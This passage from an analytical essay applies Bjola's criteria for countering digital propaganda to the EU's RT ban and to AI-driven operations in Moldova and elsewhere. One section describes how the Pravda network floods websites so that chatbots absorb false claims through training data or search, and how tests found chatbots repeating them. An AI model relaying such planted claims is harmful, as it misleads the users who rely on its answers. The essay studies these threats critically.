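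The template applies best to covert networks. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 internet domains belonging to Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that imitated the websites of real news organisations. Readers have no legitimate interest in a counterfeit newspaper, so the seizure harmed bystanders about as little as the Amaq seizure did.

### Sanctions and the ban on RT and Sputnik

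The EU has also acted against openly state-run media, at more than one level of Bjola's scale. It has taken narrow action against direct perpetrators by freezing the assets of individual propagandists and barring them from the EU. Dmitry Kiselyov, the head of the state media group Rossiya Segodnya, has been on the sanctions list since 2014, and RT's editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, since February 2022. The package that included Simonyan also covered members of the Russian government, generals and 336 members of parliament, according to the General Court of the European Union's *RT France v Council of the European Union* (2022), although mostly for Russia's actions against Ukraine rather than for propaganda.

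Sanctions like these show why it was a mistake to put decision-makers and bystanders in one category. Freezing a minister's bank account targets someone at the top of the chain of command without affecting television viewers, whereas blocking a channel affects every viewer and may not affect the minister. A government that follows Bjola's steps in order would have to wait for the gravest circumstances before sanctioning the minister, although sanctions are often the more discriminating measure.

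The EU banned RT and Sputnik on 1 March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The ban prohibits operators in the EU from broadcasting the listed outlets' content, or helping others to do so, by any means, including cable, satellite and the internet. Euronews (2022) reports that it covered RT's English, UK, German, French and Spanish editions. The Council of the EU, in which national governments sit, justified the ban by citing "continuous and concerted propaganda actions" that posed a "significant and direct threat" to public order and security. These are close to Bjola's conditions for the strongest response, high frequency and great harm. The ban also affects people who are not liable, because viewers who had done nothing wrong lost access.

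The Council said the ban should last until Russia ends its aggression and until Russia and its outlets stop their propaganda against the EU. The second condition fits Strawson's openness to renewed goodwill. The first fits less well, because RT would stay banned while the war continued even if its staff began reporting honestly.

RT France, whose Russian parent organisation is funded almost entirely by the state, asked the General Court of the European Union to annul the ban. The court refused in July 2022. It accepted two aims for the ban, which the Kyiv Independent's *EU court upholds RT France ban* gives as protecting public order and security in the EU and putting pressure on Russia to end the war. The court found the ban appropriate and necessary for those aims, reasoning that barring particular items would be unworkable with a rolling news channel and that a warning banner would have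 limited effect. It also gave weight to the ban being temporary and reversible and leaving RT's staff free to carry out research and interviews.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it. The court dealt with the audience briefly, holding that if stopping RT France from broadcasting support for aggression was justified, so was limiting the public's right to receive those broadcasts. But even if RT loses its claim to broadcast through its own misconduct, its viewers have done nothing wrong, so restricting what they can receive needs the separate lesser-evil justification that Bjola requires. Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022), in *RT France v. Council*, called the judgment arguably a "deeply-problematic" application of human rights law. Three Dutch internet providers brought their own challenge, backed by the Dutch Association of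 Journalists and a press freedom fund (Ó Fathaigh, 2022, *Dutch coalition of ISPs and media organisations initiate proceedings against EU Council*). The General Court dismissed it in March 2025. According to EU Law Live's *EU Sanctions against Disinformation and War Propaganda* (2025), the court presumed that the providers might have a right to impart information, but held that the limits on it had a basis in law, respected its essence, served a general interest and were proportionate.

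The ban was first due to run until 31 July 2022, but the EU has repeatedly renewed it and added more channels. In July 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that it also applies to a free website funded by voluntary contributions. Baldari's *Ban on broadcasting Russia Today* (2026) reports that an "operator" under the ban now includes anyone who makes the banned content available, regardless of profit, scale or duration. The case came from Germany, which is prosecuting three people for posting RT videos on a public website, according to Gazeta Tema's *EU court says RT ban covers free websites* (2026).

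Prosecuting people for reposting an RT video is very different from blocking the broadcaster. People who repost a video because they believe it do not intend to deceive, so on Bjola's definition they are not spreading digital propaganda. A criminal trial is also a much heavier burden than losing a channel. Bjola's third step allows some risk to non-liable people, but he sets no limit on how much any one of them may have to bear.

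### Whether a milder response would do

Bjola says when a strong response becomes permissible, but not whether a government must first consider if a weaker one would work. This question of necessity is central to *Cognitive warfare*, where Miller (2023) argues that a harmful technique is justified only if it is effective, no less harmful means would work, and the harm is not disproportionate to the aim. He thinks a liberal democracy in peacetime can probably manage with defensive measures, truthful messages to the hostile state's population, and deception aimed only at culpable people, such as members of that state's security agencies. He relaxes these limits for a just war, when much more is at stake.

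Miller counts a ban on RT among the defensive measures. He argues that foreign state actors have no moral right to address another country's citizens through mass media. In his view, the citizens have a right to listen, but they hold it jointly, so their elected representatives may decide on their behalf not to listen. The joint right is the weak point, because a majority that doesn't want to watch RT can switch it off, and needs some further reason to stop a minority that does. The argument also can't support the German prosecutions if the defendants belong to the political community they were addressing, because it depends on RT being foreign.

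Kovic and Rauchfleisch (2023), in *The ethics of fighting disinformation*, come to nearly the opposite view of blocking. They score thirteen kinds of intervention from 0 to 4 for effectiveness and for the harm they may do to open, equal and honest debate. They then subtract harm from effectiveness. Some of the scores are:

| Intervention | Effectiveness | Harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a source | 4 | 4 | 0 |
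| Answering with disinformation | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Labelling a source | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Fact-checking | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Deleting content | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 |

When both scores are high, they give the harm more weight and compare such measures to weapons of mass destruction. A government may use them only with a special justification and a realistic plan for sparing people who are sincerely mistaken. They criticise the EU for citing the damage from Russian disinformation without weighing the damage from the ban, and note that officials had no way to measure its impact. Russia quickly switched to other domain names, and the ban seems to have made RT more popular in some conspiracy-minded communities.

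The scores are the researchers' own judgements. They found no direct research on complete blocking, and gave it the top mark for effectiveness largely because a silenced source cannot deceive anyone. Subtracting one score from the other also assumes that a point of harm is as bad as a point of effectiveness is good. Still, the scores help to show that the General Court's test of necessity leaves out whether a stronger measure's extra effectiveness justifies its extra harm. The court was probably right that a warning label would achieve less than a ban, but moving from a label to a ban adds 2 points of effectiveness and 2.5 points of harm, so the label may still be the better measure.

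Kovic and Rauchfleisch present their approach as an alternative to Bjola's, which they call deontological, meaning that an intervention must meet certain conditions whatever its results. The label fits only partly, because proportionality and effectiveness both depend on results. Their better point is that a response has drawbacks too. Bjola's three steps measure the frequency and harm of the disinformation, but they count the drawbacks of the response only when these affect non-liable people.

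Bjola gives more attention to mild responses in a 2019 paper for diplomats, the Elcano Royal Institute's *The ‘dark side’ of digital diplomacy*. It describes five tactics, from mildest to strongest. The first, ignoring a false story, denies it publicity but may let it grow. Debunking corrects the story with evidence. "Turning the tables" uses humour, as when Canada's delegation to NATO tweeted a map for Russian soldiers who kept "accidentally" entering Ukraine. The fourth tactic, discrediting, attacks the source's credibility, as Britain's Foreign Office did after the Skripal poisoning by publicising Russia's many incompatible explanations. Bjola would keep discrediting for special circumstances, because it is likely to escalate the dispute and may do little to deter the opponent.

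The fifth tactic, disrupting, is meant to make the opponent's disinformation harder to spread. A ministry maps the network that spreads it, finds the "gatekeepers" whose accounts connect the network's parts, and gives them accurate information in the hope that they will stop sharing falsehoods. In extreme cases, the ministry works with the platforms to isolate gatekeepers who promote hate and violence. Bjola's example is Israel's foreign ministry, which has cultivated gatekeepers to contain antisemitic content.

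These tactics give a government several options before it seizes a server or bans a channel. But Bjola leaves it to diplomats to decide when to move from the first three to the last two, and his 2018 thresholds don't answer that question, because discrediting and disrupting can each be mild or severe. He also concedes that disruption raises the question of how to keep a ministry from using it to stifle legitimate criticism. The danger is considerable, since the ministry decides which of its critics belong to a hostile network, and a gatekeeper may be a sincere local opponent whose posts happen to suit Moscow. The appeals that Henschke and Reed recommend would help only if such people learned that a ministry had spoken to the platform about them.

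## What the criteria imply for AI-driven operations: Moldova's 2025 election and false content aimed at chatbots

Bjola's 2018 article does not discuss AI. He has written about AI since then, but no title on the University of Oxford's list of his publications suggests that he has applied the six attributes to it. AI-driven information operations are covert or deceptive campaigns that use AI to produce, target or spread content, or that manipulate what AI systems say. Applying the attributes to these campaigns therefore means drawing inferences from his criteria.

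### Bjola's later writing on AI

Bjola, Cassidy and Manor discussed AI-driven operations early, in *Public Diplomacy in the Digital Age*. They describe a program trained on videos of Barack Obama that could make new ones in which he seemed to say whatever its makers chose, and they imagine a fake video of Iran's Ayatollah promising to enrich uranium in secret after the nuclear agreement. They also expect propagandists to use algorithms that sort online conversations by subject and mood and pick out groups that already lean one way, then to send those groups material that hardens their view. They see the harm as lost bargaining room, because a government whose public has turned against an agreement will struggle to conclude it.

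Bjola and Manor have also sketched three scenarios for generative AI in diplomacy. In the mildest, it mainly changes diplomats' daily routines. In the most extreme, AI systems deal with one another and human diplomats become messengers. Bjola and Manor expect many foreign ministries to end up in between. The scenarios describe how diplomats will work and include little on what a state may do to an opponent.

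Bjola comes closer to the 2018 questions in NATO's *Algorithmic invasions* (2025), an article on Romania's presidential election. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known pro-Russian ultranationalist, won the first round with just under 23 per cent of the vote. Declassified intelligence reports described 25,000 TikTok accounts, some dormant since 2016, that began supporting him in the weeks before the election. The Constitutional Court annulled the result on 6 December. Bjola proposes that NATO set up a hub that uses AI and real-time data to detect such manipulation and attribute it quickly. He also wants agreed thresholds for intervention, and a task force that would post verified messages on TikTok and elsewhere with help from independent groups such as the investigators at Bellingcat.

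Verified messages and agreed thresholds fit the 2018 criteria well, but quick attribution fits less easily. In 2018 Bjola wanted governments to take attribution extremely seriously, whereas in 2025 he stresses that slow attribution gives the attacker an advantage. Both points are reasonable, but he doesn't say how sure the hub should be before it names anyone. In December 2024, for example, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu, apparently unintentionally. A hub that rushed could easily have attributed that campaign to Russia. Bellingcat might also lose some credibility by joining a NATO task force, since Bjola himself warns that such groups are credible only while they are visibly independent.

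He calls the annulment a strategic success for Russia, because Russia's aim was to erode confidence in Romania's institutions. If he is right, the annulment did some of the damage it was supposed to prevent. It also cancelled the vote of every Romanian who took part, including people who had never opened TikTok. In the article, he does not assess that harm against the 2018 condition for harming people who are not liable.

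### TikTok accounts before Moldova's election

Before Moldova's parliamentary election on 28 September 2025, reporters at the Romanian investigative outlet Context.ro looked for AI-made propaganda on TikTok, as Biro describes in *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova's elections*. They started from a report by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which had identified 215 accounts acting together on Facebook, TikTok and Instagram. They entered the report's hashtags into their own software to search for other posts and accounts pushing similar content.

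The search led the reporters to 128 TikTok accounts that posted almost nothing but AI-generated clips. These accounts had published more than 6,000 clips in two months, and the reporters judged about 2,000 of them false or inflammatory. Some claimed that the authorities would cancel the election, and another claimed that Germany would send troops. The reporters also found signs of coordination. One bot-like account had left 140 comments in recent weeks, 69 of them on just two accounts that published AI videos.

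The comments are better evidence of coordination than the shared themes are, because a search for similar content will also find sincere people who hold the same views and use the same hashtags. Biro writes that it is unclear whether the accounts belong to Matryoshka, a bot network that the independent Russian outlet The Insider ties to the Kremlin.

*Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Bentzen's (2025) briefing for the European Parliament's research service, omits that uncertainty. It cites the same investigation but describes the campaign as "linked to" Matryoshka. The change in wording is small, but it resembles the Foreign Office's mistake over Porton Down, when officials credited a source with more than it had established. A government that relied on the briefing to accuse Russia would fail Bjola's standard of prudence even if it invented nothing.

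Nobody has shown that the clips changed votes. Moldova's governing pro-European party kept its majority, so any effect was too small to prevent that, but the clips may still have changed some votes. It is also unclear whether AI made the material more attractive. One of the network's favourite accounts, "Orthodox Moldova", used ordinary footage to spread the claim that the EU threatens the Orthodox faith, and it drew 40,000 likes in a month.

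### Articles written for chatbots

The Pravda network works differently, because people hardly need to read it. According to *Disinformation Actors Already Targeting AI* (2025), a paper from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, the network has published millions of articles since 2022 on hundreds of websites that pose as local news portals in dozens of countries. Much of the text is automatically translated from Russian state media. Hajdu notes in *Russia's Information War on Your Feed and Your AI* that very few people read the sites.

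The articles can reach a chatbot's users by two routes. Developers may collect them with other web pages as training data, and a model trained on many repetitions of a claim may learn to repeat it. A chatbot with a search function may also find an article while answering a question and treat it as a source. Links from other websites can make both more likely. Bentzen reports an analysis by the Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish group CheckFirst, which found links to the network's sites in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that users of X attach to posts. Wikipedia is a common source of training data, so a false claim footnoted there may spread further than the original article.

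The best-known test comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data to AI developers. In early 2025 it put fifteen false claims from the network to ten leading chatbots. About a third of the answers repeated the claim, and seven of the ten chatbots cited articles from the network. PISM reports that a third of the chatbots repeated the false claims, but all ten did so at least once. NewsGuard wrote some of its prompts as if from a user who already believed the claim or wanted help spreading it, so the test shows how the chatbots could fail but is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see.

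Maxim Alyukov and colleagues got a much lower figure in a 2025 study for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. In their test of four chatbots, 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. They think the main cause is a lack of reliable pages on obscure subjects, so a chatbot searching for information on them finds little else. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so neither figure describes today's chatbots. Neither study tested whether users believed the answers.

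If false articles have entered the training data, developers have to filter them out. If the chatbot is searching and finding nothing better, publishing an accurate page may be enough, which is about as mild as a counter-intervention can be. News organisations also have some influence. Bentzen cites a NewsGuard count showing that 67 per cent of the news sites NewsGuard rates most highly block AI models from unpaid access. They have good commercial reasons, but blocking makes models more likely to rely on worse sources.

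### What the use of AI proves

In these cases, the truthfulness criterion requires a government to document deception and harm, and the use of AI establishes neither. In one of the Moldovan clips, the medieval prince Stephen the Great kills a bird with the face of President Maia Sandu. The clip is obviously not real footage. It is crude and hostile, and its maker may be hiding who paid for it, but it would be just as objectionable if it were hand-drawn.

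The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, found that 10 per cent of fact-checking articles in August 2025 concerned the use of AI, which Bentzen reports as a sign of growth. But this figure reflects what fact-checkers chose to write about, so presenting it as AI's share of foreign operations would be wrong.

Governments also do harm if they call things AI-generated too readily. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a real recording can dismiss it as one. Nguyen (2026) raises a related worry in *Old Propaganda, New Technology* that deepfakes, realistic fabrications of a person's image or voice, make it harder for minorities and dissidents to get others to accept their evidence. A ministry that dismissed a villager's genuine video of police violence as synthetic would add to that problem, even if it acted in good faith.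 So the standard of truthfulness should cover the claim that something is AI-generated as well as the claim that it is false.

AI makes prudence harder to judge because it weakens some familiar clues to who is behind an operation. Investigators have often noticed foreign operators by their clumsy grammar, and have taken polished work as a sign of a well-funded state. A commercial language model can give almost anyone fluent Romanian. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), a paper for a Helsinki research centre that advises governments on hybrid threats, reports that Russia-linked operators mostly use AI tools available on the open market, and that Russia lacks the resources to build much of its own. A local party's advertising agency can buy the same tools. China-linked operators also have strong domestic models, but anyone can download several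 of these, so the use of one is weak evidence of a Chinese operator.

For cases without direct proof, Bjola proposed showing a pattern of earlier conduct. This still works for conduct such as reusing servers or paying the same middlemen, but it works less well for style, because a third party can ask a model to imitate a known Russian campaign. Investigators should therefore give more weight to payments, domain registrations and account records than to how a video looks or sounds.

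### AI companies as witnesses

The companies that sell the tools hold some of the best records. A platform can see when one device controls fifty accounts, and an AI company can see what the operator asked the model to write. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted five covert operations that used its models. Two came from Russia, and one each from China, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel. OpenAI said that none had meaningfully increased its audience by using the company's services.

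This gives companies an ability that most governments lack. Whether it also gives them standing to act depends partly on the action. A company needs little standing to close an account that breaks its terms of service. Publicly accusing a foreign state is more serious, and the company's accountability for doing so is weak. Outsiders usually can't inspect the prompts behind its report, partly because it owes its users some privacy.

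Meta has gone further than most by creating an Oversight Board. In June 2025 the board criticised Facebook for failing to label and remove a viral fake recording in which Iraqi Kurdish politicians seemed to discuss rigging an election. But the board reviews Meta's decisions about content and would not normally check whether the company had blamed the right government for an operation.

Companies also have their own interests. PISM notes that OpenAI banned the use of its tools to impersonate candidates but stopped treating disinformation as a critical threat. Meta began labelling AI content in May 2024 but relies mainly on users to declare it. A company may also be reluctant to publicise how often propagandists benefit from its product, or may prefer to announce the cases it caught early.

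A government can still use such evidence. Under Bjola's criteria, it should say which findings come from the company and whether anyone else has checked them, and press for independent researchers to see the underlying records. It should not be reassured when a company reports nothing, because an operator can run a downloaded model on a private computer, leaving no company with a record of the prompts.

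### Undisclosed AI personas in reply

AI would also make it cheap for a government to respond with the same methods. Suppose a foreign ministry creates a thousand AI personas with Moldovan names, photographs and home towns, and has them answer false claims with accurate information. Bjola does not discuss such a case, but his standard of integrity seems to rule it out, because the ministry would be using fake Moldovans while objecting to their use by others.

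Skerker and Cibralic were more willing to accept accurate information under a false name, but AI personas fit their exception badly. The exception depends on the information being true, and a ministry can't promise that about thousands of conversations that no official reads, since language models sometimes make things up. Even if every post were accurate, a thousand personas posing as neighbours who reject a rumour would mislead readers about public opinion.

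The case for such personas is that honest replies often reach very few people. In the discussion about Zelensky that Warren and colleagues studied, corrections were a tiny share of the posts, and a thousand personas posting constantly could presumably raise that share. This is a real advantage, and someone who thinks elections are at stake may find it decisive.

However, the companies that detect hostile personas can also detect those run by friendly governments. The Israeli firm in OpenAI's 2024 report was STOIC. The following month, The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid for the firm's campaign, in which fake accounts posing as Americans urged members of Congress to support funding for Israel's military. The ministry denied involvement. The campaign was not mainly meant to counter disinformation, but it suggests that a government using commercial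 AI for secret personas would face a considerable risk of discovery, because a private company would hold the evidence.

The integrity criterion allows many open uses of AI, where readers know whose claim they are judging. A ministry could run a chatbot under its own name, translate its corrections with AI, or have a model draft a statement that a named official checks and signs.

### One campaign or sixty thousand posts

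Bjola's three-step scale permits stronger responses as disinformation becomes more frequent and more harmful. Automation makes frequency hard to interpret. A hypothetical country might face three hand-run operations in one year, each with 500 posts, and a single automated campaign the next, in which 200 accounts each post ten times a day for 30 days. The hand-made posts average 2,000 views each, and the automated ones 20.

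| Measure | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3 | 1 |
| Posts | 1,500 | 60,000 |
| Views | 3 million | 1.2 million |

The number of disinformation posts has risen fortyfold, while the number of operations has fallen by two-thirds and views have fallen by 60 per cent. Two officials could agree that the harm in the second year is plausibly serious, follow Bjola's scale and get every fact right, yet still choose different responses. An official who counts posts will call the frequency significant, which permits action against the direct perpetrators, such as seizing their servers. An official who counts operations will see a single case and keep to defensive measures.

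How the government should measure frequency probably depends on what it is trying to establish. Bjola uses frequency partly as a sign of ill will, and for that purpose the government should count decisions. Someone who starts a program that posts 60,000 times has made one decision to deceive, and makes another by leaving it running after the victim protests. The number of views is a better guide to harm, and evidence of what viewers then believed or did would be better still. The number of posts is mostly useful for estimating moderators' workload.

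On this approach, we can conclude little from the 6,000 Moldovan clips until we know whether one operator or several made them and how many people watched. We can conclude even less from the Pravda network's millions of articles, because few people read them. The useful figure would be how many chatbot users received a false answer because of the network, which only the AI companies can find out.

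A real case similar to the forged election notice occurred in March 2022, when hackers briefly got a deepfake of Zelensky onto a television station. In it, he seemed to order Ukrainian troops to surrender. Zelensky answered within hours with a real video of himself. The deepfake could have done enormous harm, but a quick, truthful reply seems to have been enough to counter it.

### What EU law requires

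The EU's AI Act deals mainly with disclosure. Under Article 50, providers must design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, and must put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though the duty is lighter for evident satire and art. A publisher must also disclose that a text is AI-generated if it informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. As adopted, the Act applies these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks.

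These duties serve truthfulness only by helping people learn how content was made. They may help investigators when an operator is careless, but a covert operator will ignore the duty to disclose and may remove the marks or use a tool that never adds them. The duties also don't require content to be true, so a chatbot can repeat a Pravda story and still comply fully with the duty to identify itself as AI. Article 5 bans certain manipulative or deceptive uses of AI, but only where they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Regulators who rely on it will face the same problem of proof as the governments Bjola discusses.

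The Digital Services Act does more for accountability and responsibility. Under Articles 34 and 35, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks that their services pose to elections and public debate. They must weigh these measures against freedom of expression and submit to independent audits. Approved researchers can request data to study the risks, which could supply some of the evidence that truthfulness requires. The Commission used the Act to open an investigation into TikTok after the Romanian election. The Act applies less clearly to chatbots, and PISM wants the law to state more clearly what AI companies must do about false content in their models' answers. Nguyen also considers the EU's rules a significant advance with structural limits.

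Both laws mostly regulate companies. They do not set how much evidence a foreign minister needs before blaming Moscow, or when to move from a rebuttal to sanctions, so prudence and much of responsibility remain matters for governments. Integrity also remains a matter for them in military and national security work, where it is under most pressure. The AI Act's disclosure rules can apply to a civilian ministry that publishes a deepfake, but the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army unit that used such a system to run a thousand fake Moldovan personas would not have to disclose them under the Act.
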